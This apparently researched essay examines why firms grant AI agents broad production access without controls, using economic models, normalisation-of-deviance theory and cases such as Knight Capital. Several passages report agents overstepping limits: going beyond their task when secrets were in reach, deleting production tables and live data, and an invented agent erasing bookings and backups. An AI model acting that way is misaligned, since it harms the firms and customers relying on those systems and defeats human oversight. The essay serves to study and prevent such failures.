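# Why firms give AI agents broad access without adequate controls

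## How AI agents get access, and who in a firm decides

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and acts on the results. Firms use agents to write and test software, process documents, answer customers and run cloud servers. Some of this work involves production, the live systems and data that customers and staff depend on. Engineers usually try a change first on staging, a separate copy where mistakes do little harm. An agent can damage production only if it has access to it. People in the firm decide what access the agent gets, or leave the matter undecided.

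*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into an action, such as a database command, and feeds the result back. Most systems accept the command only with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The database checks that the credential is valid and covers the command, but it cannot check whether anyone wanted the command. If the agent uses an engineer's credential, the database also cannot tell the agent from the engineer. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, lists this weakness among four recurring failures.

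### Routes to a credential

The simplest way for an agent to get access is to inherit it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent running on a developer's laptop has the developer's own access, including stored passwords, without anyone having to grant it. The same happens on cloud servers. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls the access an agent gets from its environment "ambient authority" and describes how it can grow. An agent confined to a restricted environment may still be able to start a deployment pipeline, the automated process that puts new code into production, and the pipeline runs with production credentials. Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small test with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the agent's environment contained secrets, the agent went beyond its task in all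 ten unprotected runs. Goel designed the scenario to expose the weakness, so the result does not show how often this happens in firms.

Firms can also issue a key to the agent. A carefully issued key gives the agent its own identity, with rights that somebody chose for it and can withdraw, but firms in a hurry issue one key that never expires and that several agents share. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that attackers can steal such keys and then act under a trusted agent's name.

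Agents also find keys by accident, because they have to read files to do their work and people leave keys in files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safety checks in the company's coding agent, lists an agent using a credential it happened to find as one source of danger. The person who stored the key may not know everything it can do. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder of the software firm PocketOS did not know that a key for managing web domains could also delete live data.

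Least privilege is a long-standing security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it already applies to AI agents.

Applying the rule to an agent is harder. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers keep code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. Summarising one project's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that project alone. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but if the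 user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it has to write code. Somebody must then issue another token, unless the first one was broad. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) distinguish an agent's mandate, which is what people have asked and allowed it to do, from its effective authority, which is what it can cause with its tools, credentials and connections. Blast radius, the damage one wrong action with a given credential can do, depends on effective authority, so wording the task carefully does not reduce the blast radius.

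### What each control would stop

A control is anything that limits, checks, stops or reverses an agent's action. In an invented example, an engineer at a booking software firm asks a coding agent to repair the staging database, whose tables no longer match the program. The settings file lists the addresses of the staging and live databases, along with a single key, issued two years ago, that works on both. The agent mistakes the live address for the staging one and deletes the live tables in order to rebuild them, erasing forty thousand bookings within seconds. The backups are on the same server and can be opened with the same key, and the agent deletes them too, mistaking them for leftover files, so the firm has no copy of the bookings.

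If the firm adds a separate backup, made every night at two, that the agent's key cannot reach, the deletion still happens, but the firm can restore the data. It loses twelve hours of bookings, plus the time it spends offline. Adding a halt command, which stops the agent mid-task, doesn't change the outcome, because the damage is complete before anyone notices. Halting helps against harm that is slow or repeated.

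A cap slows this harm. Suppose the database lets this key delete at most 500 records an hour, and counts deleting a table as deleting every record in it. The command to delete the whole table fails, and the refusal sets off an alert. The agent may try again in smaller batches, but it can delete at most 500 bookings in the first hour, and the engineer has most of that hour to use the halt command.

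An approval step requires a named person to agree before an action goes ahead. It prevents damage if an engineer reads the request, notices that it targets a live database and refuses, but people often approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure proves little. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Engineers guarding their own live database may well do better, because the testers had little to lose in a practice environment and Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check.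 Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that people do look when the question is larger and comes less often.

The remaining control is a narrow permission. The firm replaces the old key with one that opens only staging. If the agent makes the same mistake again, the live database rejects the command without anyone having to notice the error. At worst, the engineer has to rebuild staging. This works only if the agent can't reach another key that opens the live database, so the firm also has to remove old keys from its files.

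All of these controls have drawbacks. Goel rates human approval as the most secure choice for sensitive operations but the worst for delay and for the agent's independence. Restricted environments block some legitimate work, and narrow tokens require a system and staff to issue them. The people who would have to spend the extra time and effort are often not the people who would be held responsible if an agent deleted something.

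### The chain of decisions

The booking firm gave an agent the power to delete its live database through a series of small decisions, without anyone deciding that the agent should have that power. Most of those decisions would have looked reasonable to the people making them.

Executives first set an adoption goal, such as having every engineering team use agents by the end of the quarter. If the goal is a number of users and teams get no time to sort out access, they will meet it with whatever access already exists. A team then picks a tool and gets the supplier's default settings, which can change. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced approval requests with automatic checking as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Administrators can fix the setting for a whole firm, but if nobody at the firm looks at the settings, the supplier decides.

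Next an engineer grants access, usually while trying to get something else done. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, describe an anonymised case in which three developers ran agents with approvals switched off because the interruptions slowed their work. The agents' environments held credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted production tables. The developers had made these temporary tables themselves and meant to rebuild them, so no harm followed, and the organisation did not class the deletions as incidents. But nothing in the set-up distinguished temporary tables from critical ones. Salomon and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and make no claim about how common it is.

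Security staff may never hear of the arrangement. If they do review it, they can approve each part and miss the danger of the combination, such as an agent that holds a production credential and has its approval step disabled. They may also review it only once. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes a hypothetical procurement agent that receives broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", with its permissions checked only at the start. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent inherits all of that access. Reviewers have had this guide since May 2026, but more detailed official guidance is unfinished. NIST's cybersecurity centre was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, after it had summarised the first round.

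Someone then decides whether to approve the model or agent for wider use. At an AI company, this formal check is called the release review. Reviewers may ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The review can come too late, because internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, can begin before public release, and an agent may already hold real credentials by the time it is reviewed. Reviewers can also fail to check what an agent has access to, as when the booking firm's reviewer clears "a tool for staging" without asking which systems the key works on.

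Finally, the board of directors may receive a report on the firm's agents. If the report covers only how many teams use agents, directors will not learn from it what those agents can delete. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, directors' duty of oversight requires them to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and then to monitor it.

In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) observes that responsibility for a harmful action may lie with the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of the tool or the manager who approved it, and that standard responsibility charts do not settle which. Ordinary alarms are little help because they respond to errors, and a successful deletion produces none. Iyer derived these gaps from a model of how teams divide responsibility and did not observe any teams, so the paper shows where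 gaps would arise in firms organised this way, but not how many firms are. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent have an identifiable party answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it.

### Governance failure, model error and software defect

A governance failure is a failure in how an organisation assigns, limits, reviews or supervises authority. A model error is a wrong choice by the model. In an example from Anthropic, an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. A software defect is a fault in a program that stops it working as its makers intended. Salomon and colleagues cite a flaw, since patched, in the part of Claude Code that asks for confirmation.

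A single deletion can involve all of these faults at once. Suppose the booking firm had an approval step, but a bug left the server's address out of the approval request. The agent chose the wrong database, the engineer could not see which one, and the firm had left in place a key that opened both. If any one of these faults had been absent, the bookings would probably have survived. A better model would make the mistake less often, and a patch would fix the request, but the next agent could still use the key to open both databases.

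Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that a careless model, too much authority and a misunderstood task each call for a different fix, so it matters how an investigator picks the cause. When a report names several causes, they label the incident with the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. This rule is sensible for testing models, but it draws attention away from organisational causes.

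### Employees and agents

Firms often give trusted staff more access than a given day's work requires. This is tolerable partly because staff are slow, few and afraid of losing their jobs. Agents work at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can step in. A firm can also run many copies of one agent, all with the same flaw, whereas different employees would make different mistakes. Dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a limited budget for extra access, which something outside the agent must enforce because an agent "has no fear of audit". They would also show the agent how much of the budget each extra right would use, so that it can choose actions that need less access, but they leave open how well this would work.

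Much of what firms know about managing people also applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues list minimum permissions, audit trails, and separation of duties, so that whoever starts a consequential action cannot also approve it. Firms that skip these controls for agents are failing to apply rules they already have.

### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders can rarely observe this chain, so most evidence about it is indirect. Theories from economics and the study of organisations explain why a step in the chain might fail, but cannot establish that it failed in a particular firm. Official investigators can often compel documents and testimony, so their findings on causes carry unusual weight, though many of the systems they have examined are older kinds of automation. Case reports describe one event in detail, but often come from a party with a reason to blame someone else.

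Catalogues of many such reports show which types of failure recur among those that became public. Researchers can test the reports by reconstructing the incidents. Wang and colleagues do this offline, with and without the suspected hazard, and can show that sharing a database between testing and production leads current models to delete live data. They cannot see the company's logs or learn why it shared the database. Internal documents and field studies come closest to showing people's reasons, but they cover few firms. Surveys and measurements can establish how common broad access is, but usually not why firms grant it. Board and court records show what information directors received and what the law required of them, mostly in cases that ended in a dispute. Release records contain an AI company's own account of what it checked before a launch.

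## Theories of why firms leave controls out

The engineer at the invented booking firm left in place a key that opened both the staging and the live database. Economists and sociologists have offered several explanations for choices like this, most of them older than AI agents. The firm may reward people for other work, or it may expect others to bear most of the damage. Rivals may overtake a firm that stops to check. A practice that once looked risky may have slowly become normal. An outsider who saw only the key could not tell which explanation was right, so each needs a testable prediction. Leaving the key in place may also have been a reasonable decision.

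### Rewarding what is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. (The "agent" in the title is a human worker.) They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that rewarding one task draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, and factory workers paid by the piece may neglect the machines.

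A simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits the engineer's job. The engineer divides effort between delivery, t1, and control work, t2, such as limiting what keys can access and testing backups. The firm can count what the engineer delivers and pays a bonus of b for each unit. It can't easily measure control work, because a poorly protected system can, with luck, look the same as a well-protected one for months. The engineer still does some control work out of private concern, valuing each unit at m. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work willingly without extra pay.

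Effort has a cost, ½(t1² + t2²) + k·t1·t2. If k is between 0 and 1, time spent on one task makes the other more of a burden. The engineer therefore chooses t1 and t2 to maximise:

b·t1 + m·t2 − ½(t1² + t2²) − k·t1·t2

At the best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly what it costs, so b = t1 + k·t2 and m = t2 + k·t1. Solving these two equations gives:

t1 = (b − km)/(1 − k²)

t2 = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

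The bonus has a minus sign in the second formula, so raising it reduces control work. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, the results are:

| Bonus (b) | Delivery (t1) | Control work (t2) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The engineer's concern for safety, m, is the same in every row. Total effort rises with the bonus, so a manager would see the engineer working hard and finishing more work.

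Suppose each unit of either task is worth 2 to the firm. A manager who thinks only about delivery sets the bonus at 2 and gets no control work. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for an employee who doesn't mind risk is the value of delivery minus k times the value of control work. With k at 0.5, that is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The best bonus is lower still if the employee dislikes uncertain pay. Since the firm can't pay for control work directly, it has to encourage it by paying less for delivery. In one of their cases, both tasks draw on a single pool of attention and the unmeasured task is essential, so the best contract has no bonus.

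The result depends on k being positive. Some controls make delivery easier. For example, an agent in a well-built test environment can run for hours without asking permission, because it can't reach anything valuable. For such controls, k is negative. With k = −0.5, raising the bonus from 1 to 2 increases control work from 2 to 2.67. A firm can therefore keep its bonuses if it makes the safe way of working the faster one.

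Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe remedies that don't change how employees are paid. An employer who can't measure how careful employees are can restrict what they do, for example by removing production keys from developers' laptops. It can also put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. In their model, the employer should make one person responsible for each task, but firms often don't settle who is responsible for an AI agent's actions.

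The evidence for this theory comes from studies of electronics sales and fast food. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales revenue but typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus. These findings support the theory as an account of pay, but the studies did not examine how firms decide how much access to give AI agents.

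If the theory explains why firms give AI agents broad access, teams should do less work on controls when their firm starts rewarding delivery or the use of agents, and the drop should be largest in the teams with the largest rewards. Those teams should be as worried about accidents as before. Work on controls should recover when the firm cuts the reward, even without new security training. If teams with no such reward neglect controls just as much, something other than the reward is the cause.

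### Losses that fall on other people

Well-motivated engineers can still lack the money for controls. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. If the firm spends nothing extra, its expected loss is vL, where v is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. Gordon and Loeb had human attackers in mind, but the same calculation applies to an agent that sends a destructive command by mistake, with v as the chance that the command goes through.

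Spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of success. In the simplest case they study, it falls from v to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its remaining expected loss:

z + vL/(αz + 1)

It should keep spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. That stops being true when αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, which gives:

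z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

For a hypothetical firm, let v be 0.5, L be $1 million, and α be 0.00001 per dollar, a value Gordon and Loeb use in their examples. The firm spends about $124,000, which lowers the chance that a destructive command succeeds from 50% to about 22%.

Suppose the same failure would also cost customers and other outsiders $3 million, which they could not recover from the firm. If the firm had to bear the whole $4 million, it would spend about $347,000 on controls, and the chance of failure would fall to about 11%. The extra $224,000 in spending would reduce total expected losses by about $447,000. But only a quarter of that saving, about $112,000, would go to the firm, so it would not spend the extra money.

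The gap is starker when the firm has little to lose. If its own loss, L, is $200,000, the formula gives zero, but adding the outsiders' $3 million raises the right amount to $300,000.

Gordon and Loeb counted only the firm's own losses, so applying their formula to other people's losses goes beyond their paper. But it is well established that losses falling on outsiders may lead private firms to underinvest in security. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that this may happen even when firms act rationally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and adds that incentives are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Agents that use an engineer's credential can make harm harder to trace.

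If this explanation is right, a firm should protect its own revenue more carefully than its customers' data, even when one agent can reach both. Its controls should also tighten when a contract, a court or an insurer shifts losses onto it, even if the technology stays the same. The explanation fits leaks of customer data better than accidents like the booking firm's, because a company that loses its own live database suffers much of the damage itself. Gordon and Loeb also left out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the security chief. They modeled the firm as making one decision with one set of interests, but few real firms grant access that way.

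### Competition

Imagine two rival firms that are each about to give coding agents access to production. Each can review the access first or skip the review. If they make the same choice, they share the market and each earns 10. If only one skips, it launches sooner and takes 4 of the other's earnings. Skipping also exposes a firm to accidents that cost it 3 on average.

| | B reviews | B skips |
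|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 11 |
| **A skips** | A earns 11, B earns 6 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B reviews, A earns 11 by skipping and 10 by reviewing. If B skips, A earns 7 by skipping and 6 by reviewing. A therefore skips whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, even if both managers fully understand the danger. Each earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

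The result depends on the gain from launching first, which is 4, and the firm's own expected loss from accidents, which is 3. Firms are trapped only if the expected loss is above zero and below the gain from launching first. Suppose a court makes firms pay for harm to customers, and the expected loss rises to 5. If its rival reviews, a firm now earns 10 by reviewing and 9 by skipping. If its rival skips, it earns 6 by reviewing and 5 by skipping, so both firms review. Reputation can have the same effect if an accident drives away future customers, but only if those customers hear about it.

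If customers can observe safety and some wait for the firm that reviewed its agents, the gain from launching first might fall from 4 to 2. A firm that skips review while its rival reviews then earns 9, and the rival earns 8 rather than 7, so both firms again review.

Competing firms may also face no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, while two who both choose the safe option earn 1 each, so in a single round neither would regret being unsafe. A dilemma can arise only over the whole race, because unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster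 exceeds about 13%. Anyone who blames competition for missing controls has to show that the firms would have been better off with the controls.

Most of the recent work on this theory is about companies racing to build powerful AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the argument to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of being first weakens the incentive to be safe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each of two firms takes into account its own ruin but not its rival's, so both deploy too early. Under some conditions, they race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

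Other models allow more restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When neither firm is ahead, they pause together unless their technology is too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, secrecy makes such restraint harder because neither firm can see the other's progress.

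An ordinary firm that uses agents, such as a booking firm, will probably not lose its market if it spends a week replacing old keys. For such firms, competition may even favour safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models several firms that use one provider's AI model and compete for the same customers. Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a firm that makes its system safer can produce more cheaply and take sales from its rivals. As a result, firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because the firms don't pay it for the full benefit.

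Tsoy's result depends on the assumptions that the firms using the model bear all the accident costs, that the accidents are limited, and that no firm gains by launching first. The payoff table, by contrast, assumes that speed wins customers. Which assumption about speed is closer to the truth will vary by market, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that researchers should establish the effects of competition in each setting instead of presuming them.

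If competition is the cause, reviews should get shorter after a rival's launch, and firms should skip more reviews where buyers can't check. Firms that leave controls out only to keep up with rivals should also welcome a rule that binds everyone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because one of the leading companies might also welcome a rule that held back its challengers.

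### Drift

The explanations so far involve somebody weighing trade-offs, even if the incentives are bad. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how a workplace can become dangerous without anyone weighing the danger. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three limits. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third.

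Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and employees try small changes and keep the ones that save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People usually notice these pressures every day, but they may not notice the limit until they have crossed it. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thought they worked only for as long as somebody kept them going.

When a system has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences.

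Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berths, time pressure from managers and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how all their decisions combined. Rasmussen concluded that removing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident until something else caused it.

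The booking firm could drift in the same way. In January an engineer turns off approval requests because the agent's key gives access only to staging. In April another engineer extends the key's access to fix an urgent fault, knowing that the firm keeps its backups on a separate server. In July a third moves the backups to the main server to save money, believing that agents have to ask before they delete anything. Each engineer relies on a defence that a colleague has already removed or will later remove.

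The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people's beliefs change during such a slide. She examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986 when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen and recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the shuttle kept coming back safely, and people at NASA came to treat each return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that flying was unsafe.

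Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing it as a violation. In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe and did not knowingly risk the seven crew members' lives to keep to a schedule. A summary of her book, AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), adds that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation and that people explained away unwelcome test results.

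NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come loose on every mission. A few days after the accident, Vaughan writes, the shuttle programme's manager held up a large piece of foam, doubted that it was the cause and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." The board explained both accidents partly by the normalisation of deviance. This is less independent support for the theory than it seems, because the board had asked Vaughan to take part in its work, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

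Writers on computer security used the idea of normalization of deviance well before AI agents. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, Schneier (2016) applied it to staff who ignore procedures because they think they know better. This is a looser use of the term than Vaughan's, since the engineers she studied followed procedure and believed they were being careful.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI agents. Rehberger argues that companies let the output of unreliable models trigger consequential actions, usually without trouble, and then drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He says they treat the absence of a successful attack as proof that their security is good.

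A clean record can reassure a team even when an agent is likely to do serious damage later. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage on any task, it has about a 74% chance of getting through its first 300 tasks without any. A team that has watched 300 good results will naturally relax, but the chance of getting through 3,000 tasks is only about 5%. Past success is some evidence of safety, but it doesn't cover the new situation when a team increases an agent's workload tenfold or gives it a more powerful key.

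Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that build AI. They describe pressure to release products, false comfort from earlier releases, internal divisions that keep safety findings from decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. They acknowledge that their examples of disasters can show how drift works but not how often it leads to accidents, because investigators rarely study organisations that drifted without having one. They also concede that what they see at AI companies could equally be a sign of organisations learning under difficult conditions.

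Barkett and colleagues propose using the safety policies that AI companies publish and revise to test whether the companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal. If the companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive over time. The test requires no inside access, and they leave it for future work.

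A firm that uses agents could apply a similar test to its own access records. If there is drift, the records should show many small extensions of access, few reversals, and "temporary" exceptions that never end. The extensions should follow quiet periods, even when bonuses and competitors haven't changed, and staff should describe the result as normal. In the case from Salomon and colleagues, the organisation's agents deleted production tables and it saw no incident. This is slight evidence of drift, but the tables were temporary, so the organisation may have been right.

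### When broad access is a sound bet

All four explanations treat missing controls as a failure. A manager might reply that controls take time, that most of what an agent does is harmless, and that a firm that prevented every accident would get little done. Gordon and Loeb's model supports part of this. With the α used above, a firm whose expected loss is $100,000 or less should spend nothing extra on protection. In the two broad families of cases they study, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. In one of those families, protecting very exposed systems is so expensive that the firm does better to spend its money elsewhere.

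The manager's case for leaving controls out is strongest for approval steps. Suppose each approval takes one minute of an engineer's time, which costs $1.50, and one action in 100,000 would do $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1 per action, so approvals would cost more than they saved even if the engineer caught every dangerous request. If engineers refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, each approval would prevent only about 14 cents of expected damage.

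Using the same numbers, the expected damage over 10,000 actions is $10,000. If a key that gives the agent access only to staging prevents nearly all of that damage and costs $4,500, including the cost of delayed work, the firm should issue it. A manager who has shown that approval steps are a waste of time has not shown that the agent should be able to delete the live database, because each control needs a separate calculation.

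Rasmussen also gives the manager some support. He found that operators who broke formal rules often had good reasons, given their workload and deadlines. He also thought working close to a limit people can see may be safer than demanding a wide margin that they will erode under pressure. Strict limits on agents could backfire in this way if engineers got around them by running agents on their own laptops with their own credentials.

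Broad access is a sound bet only if the firm would bear any losses itself or has the informed consent of those who would, and only if it could survive the worst outcome. A firm that risks its customers' records may be acting in its own interest, but its customers would bear some of the losses. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes. A small company that could lose its only copy of its data should not decide based on averages, although a separate, tested backup might make the same access acceptable.

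The firm also needs a reasonable estimate of how often agents do harm. It can learn little about fifty copies of an agent in production from running one on staging. Finally, somebody with the authority to accept the risk must know what the agent can reach, and must reconsider the decision when the model, the key or the workload changes. The founder of PocketOS could not judge the risk because he did not know what his key could do.

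A firm that takes a calculated risk should give agents wide access where mistakes are easy to reverse and narrow access where they are not. It should be able to say who accepted the risk and which alternatives that person rejected. If an accident falls within the range the firm planned for, the firm has little reason to change its controls. A firm that hurriedly removes old keys and separates its backups after one deletion may have learned that agents are more dangerous than it thought. But if those fixes were easy and the danger was already public, the firm more likely never weighed the risk.

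## Official investigations of automated systems that failed

Government investigators can often compel a firm to hand over its emails, logs and written procedures, and can question its staff. This lets them establish who knew about a danger and which safeguards the firm already had, without relying on the firm's own account. Their findings are therefore the strongest kind of evidence on organisational causes.

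Evidence from official investigations has limits. Investigators study accidents, so they rarely learn how many firms had the same gaps and came to no harm. Their findings also depend on their task. A market regulator asks whether a firm broke a rule, while an accident investigator asks what would prevent the next accident. Each kind of investigator has completed a detailed inquiry into an automated system that had too few controls, though neither system was a language-model agent.

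### Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's securities markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to changes Knight had made over nine years.

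The software, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of its old functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when a customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. This code was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on-off setting.

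Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the programme started, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, which left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning.

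The technician made the immediate error, but it became a disaster because of how Knight had organized its work. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

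When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and Power Peg started running on those too.

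When this happened, Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent it, the SEC's market access rule, which was adopted in 2010 and applied to Knight from July 2011. The rule requires a broker with direct access to the exchanges to set credit and capital limits in advance and automatically block orders that would exceed them. The broker must also block clearly erroneous orders, keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

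Knight reviewed its controls before the deadline and decided that they met the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS, the firm's router, malfunctioned, and nobody checked whether the firm could stop it. In March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate.

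An earlier accident might have prompted that check. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Of the theories about missing controls, drift fits this history best. Knight left old code in place, moved a counter and reused a setting, and none of this did visible harm until the three combined. The theory that firms neglect losses that fall on others fits badly, because Knight itself bore a ruinous loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of that loss.

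The SEC did not establish why the SMARS group worked without a second check. The exchange's launch date may have put the group under time pressure, but the SEC made no finding about that. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so it never contested them at a hearing.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers both the car and the company. The NTSB, a US agency that investigates transport accidents, does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports from being used in civil suits for damages.

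The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

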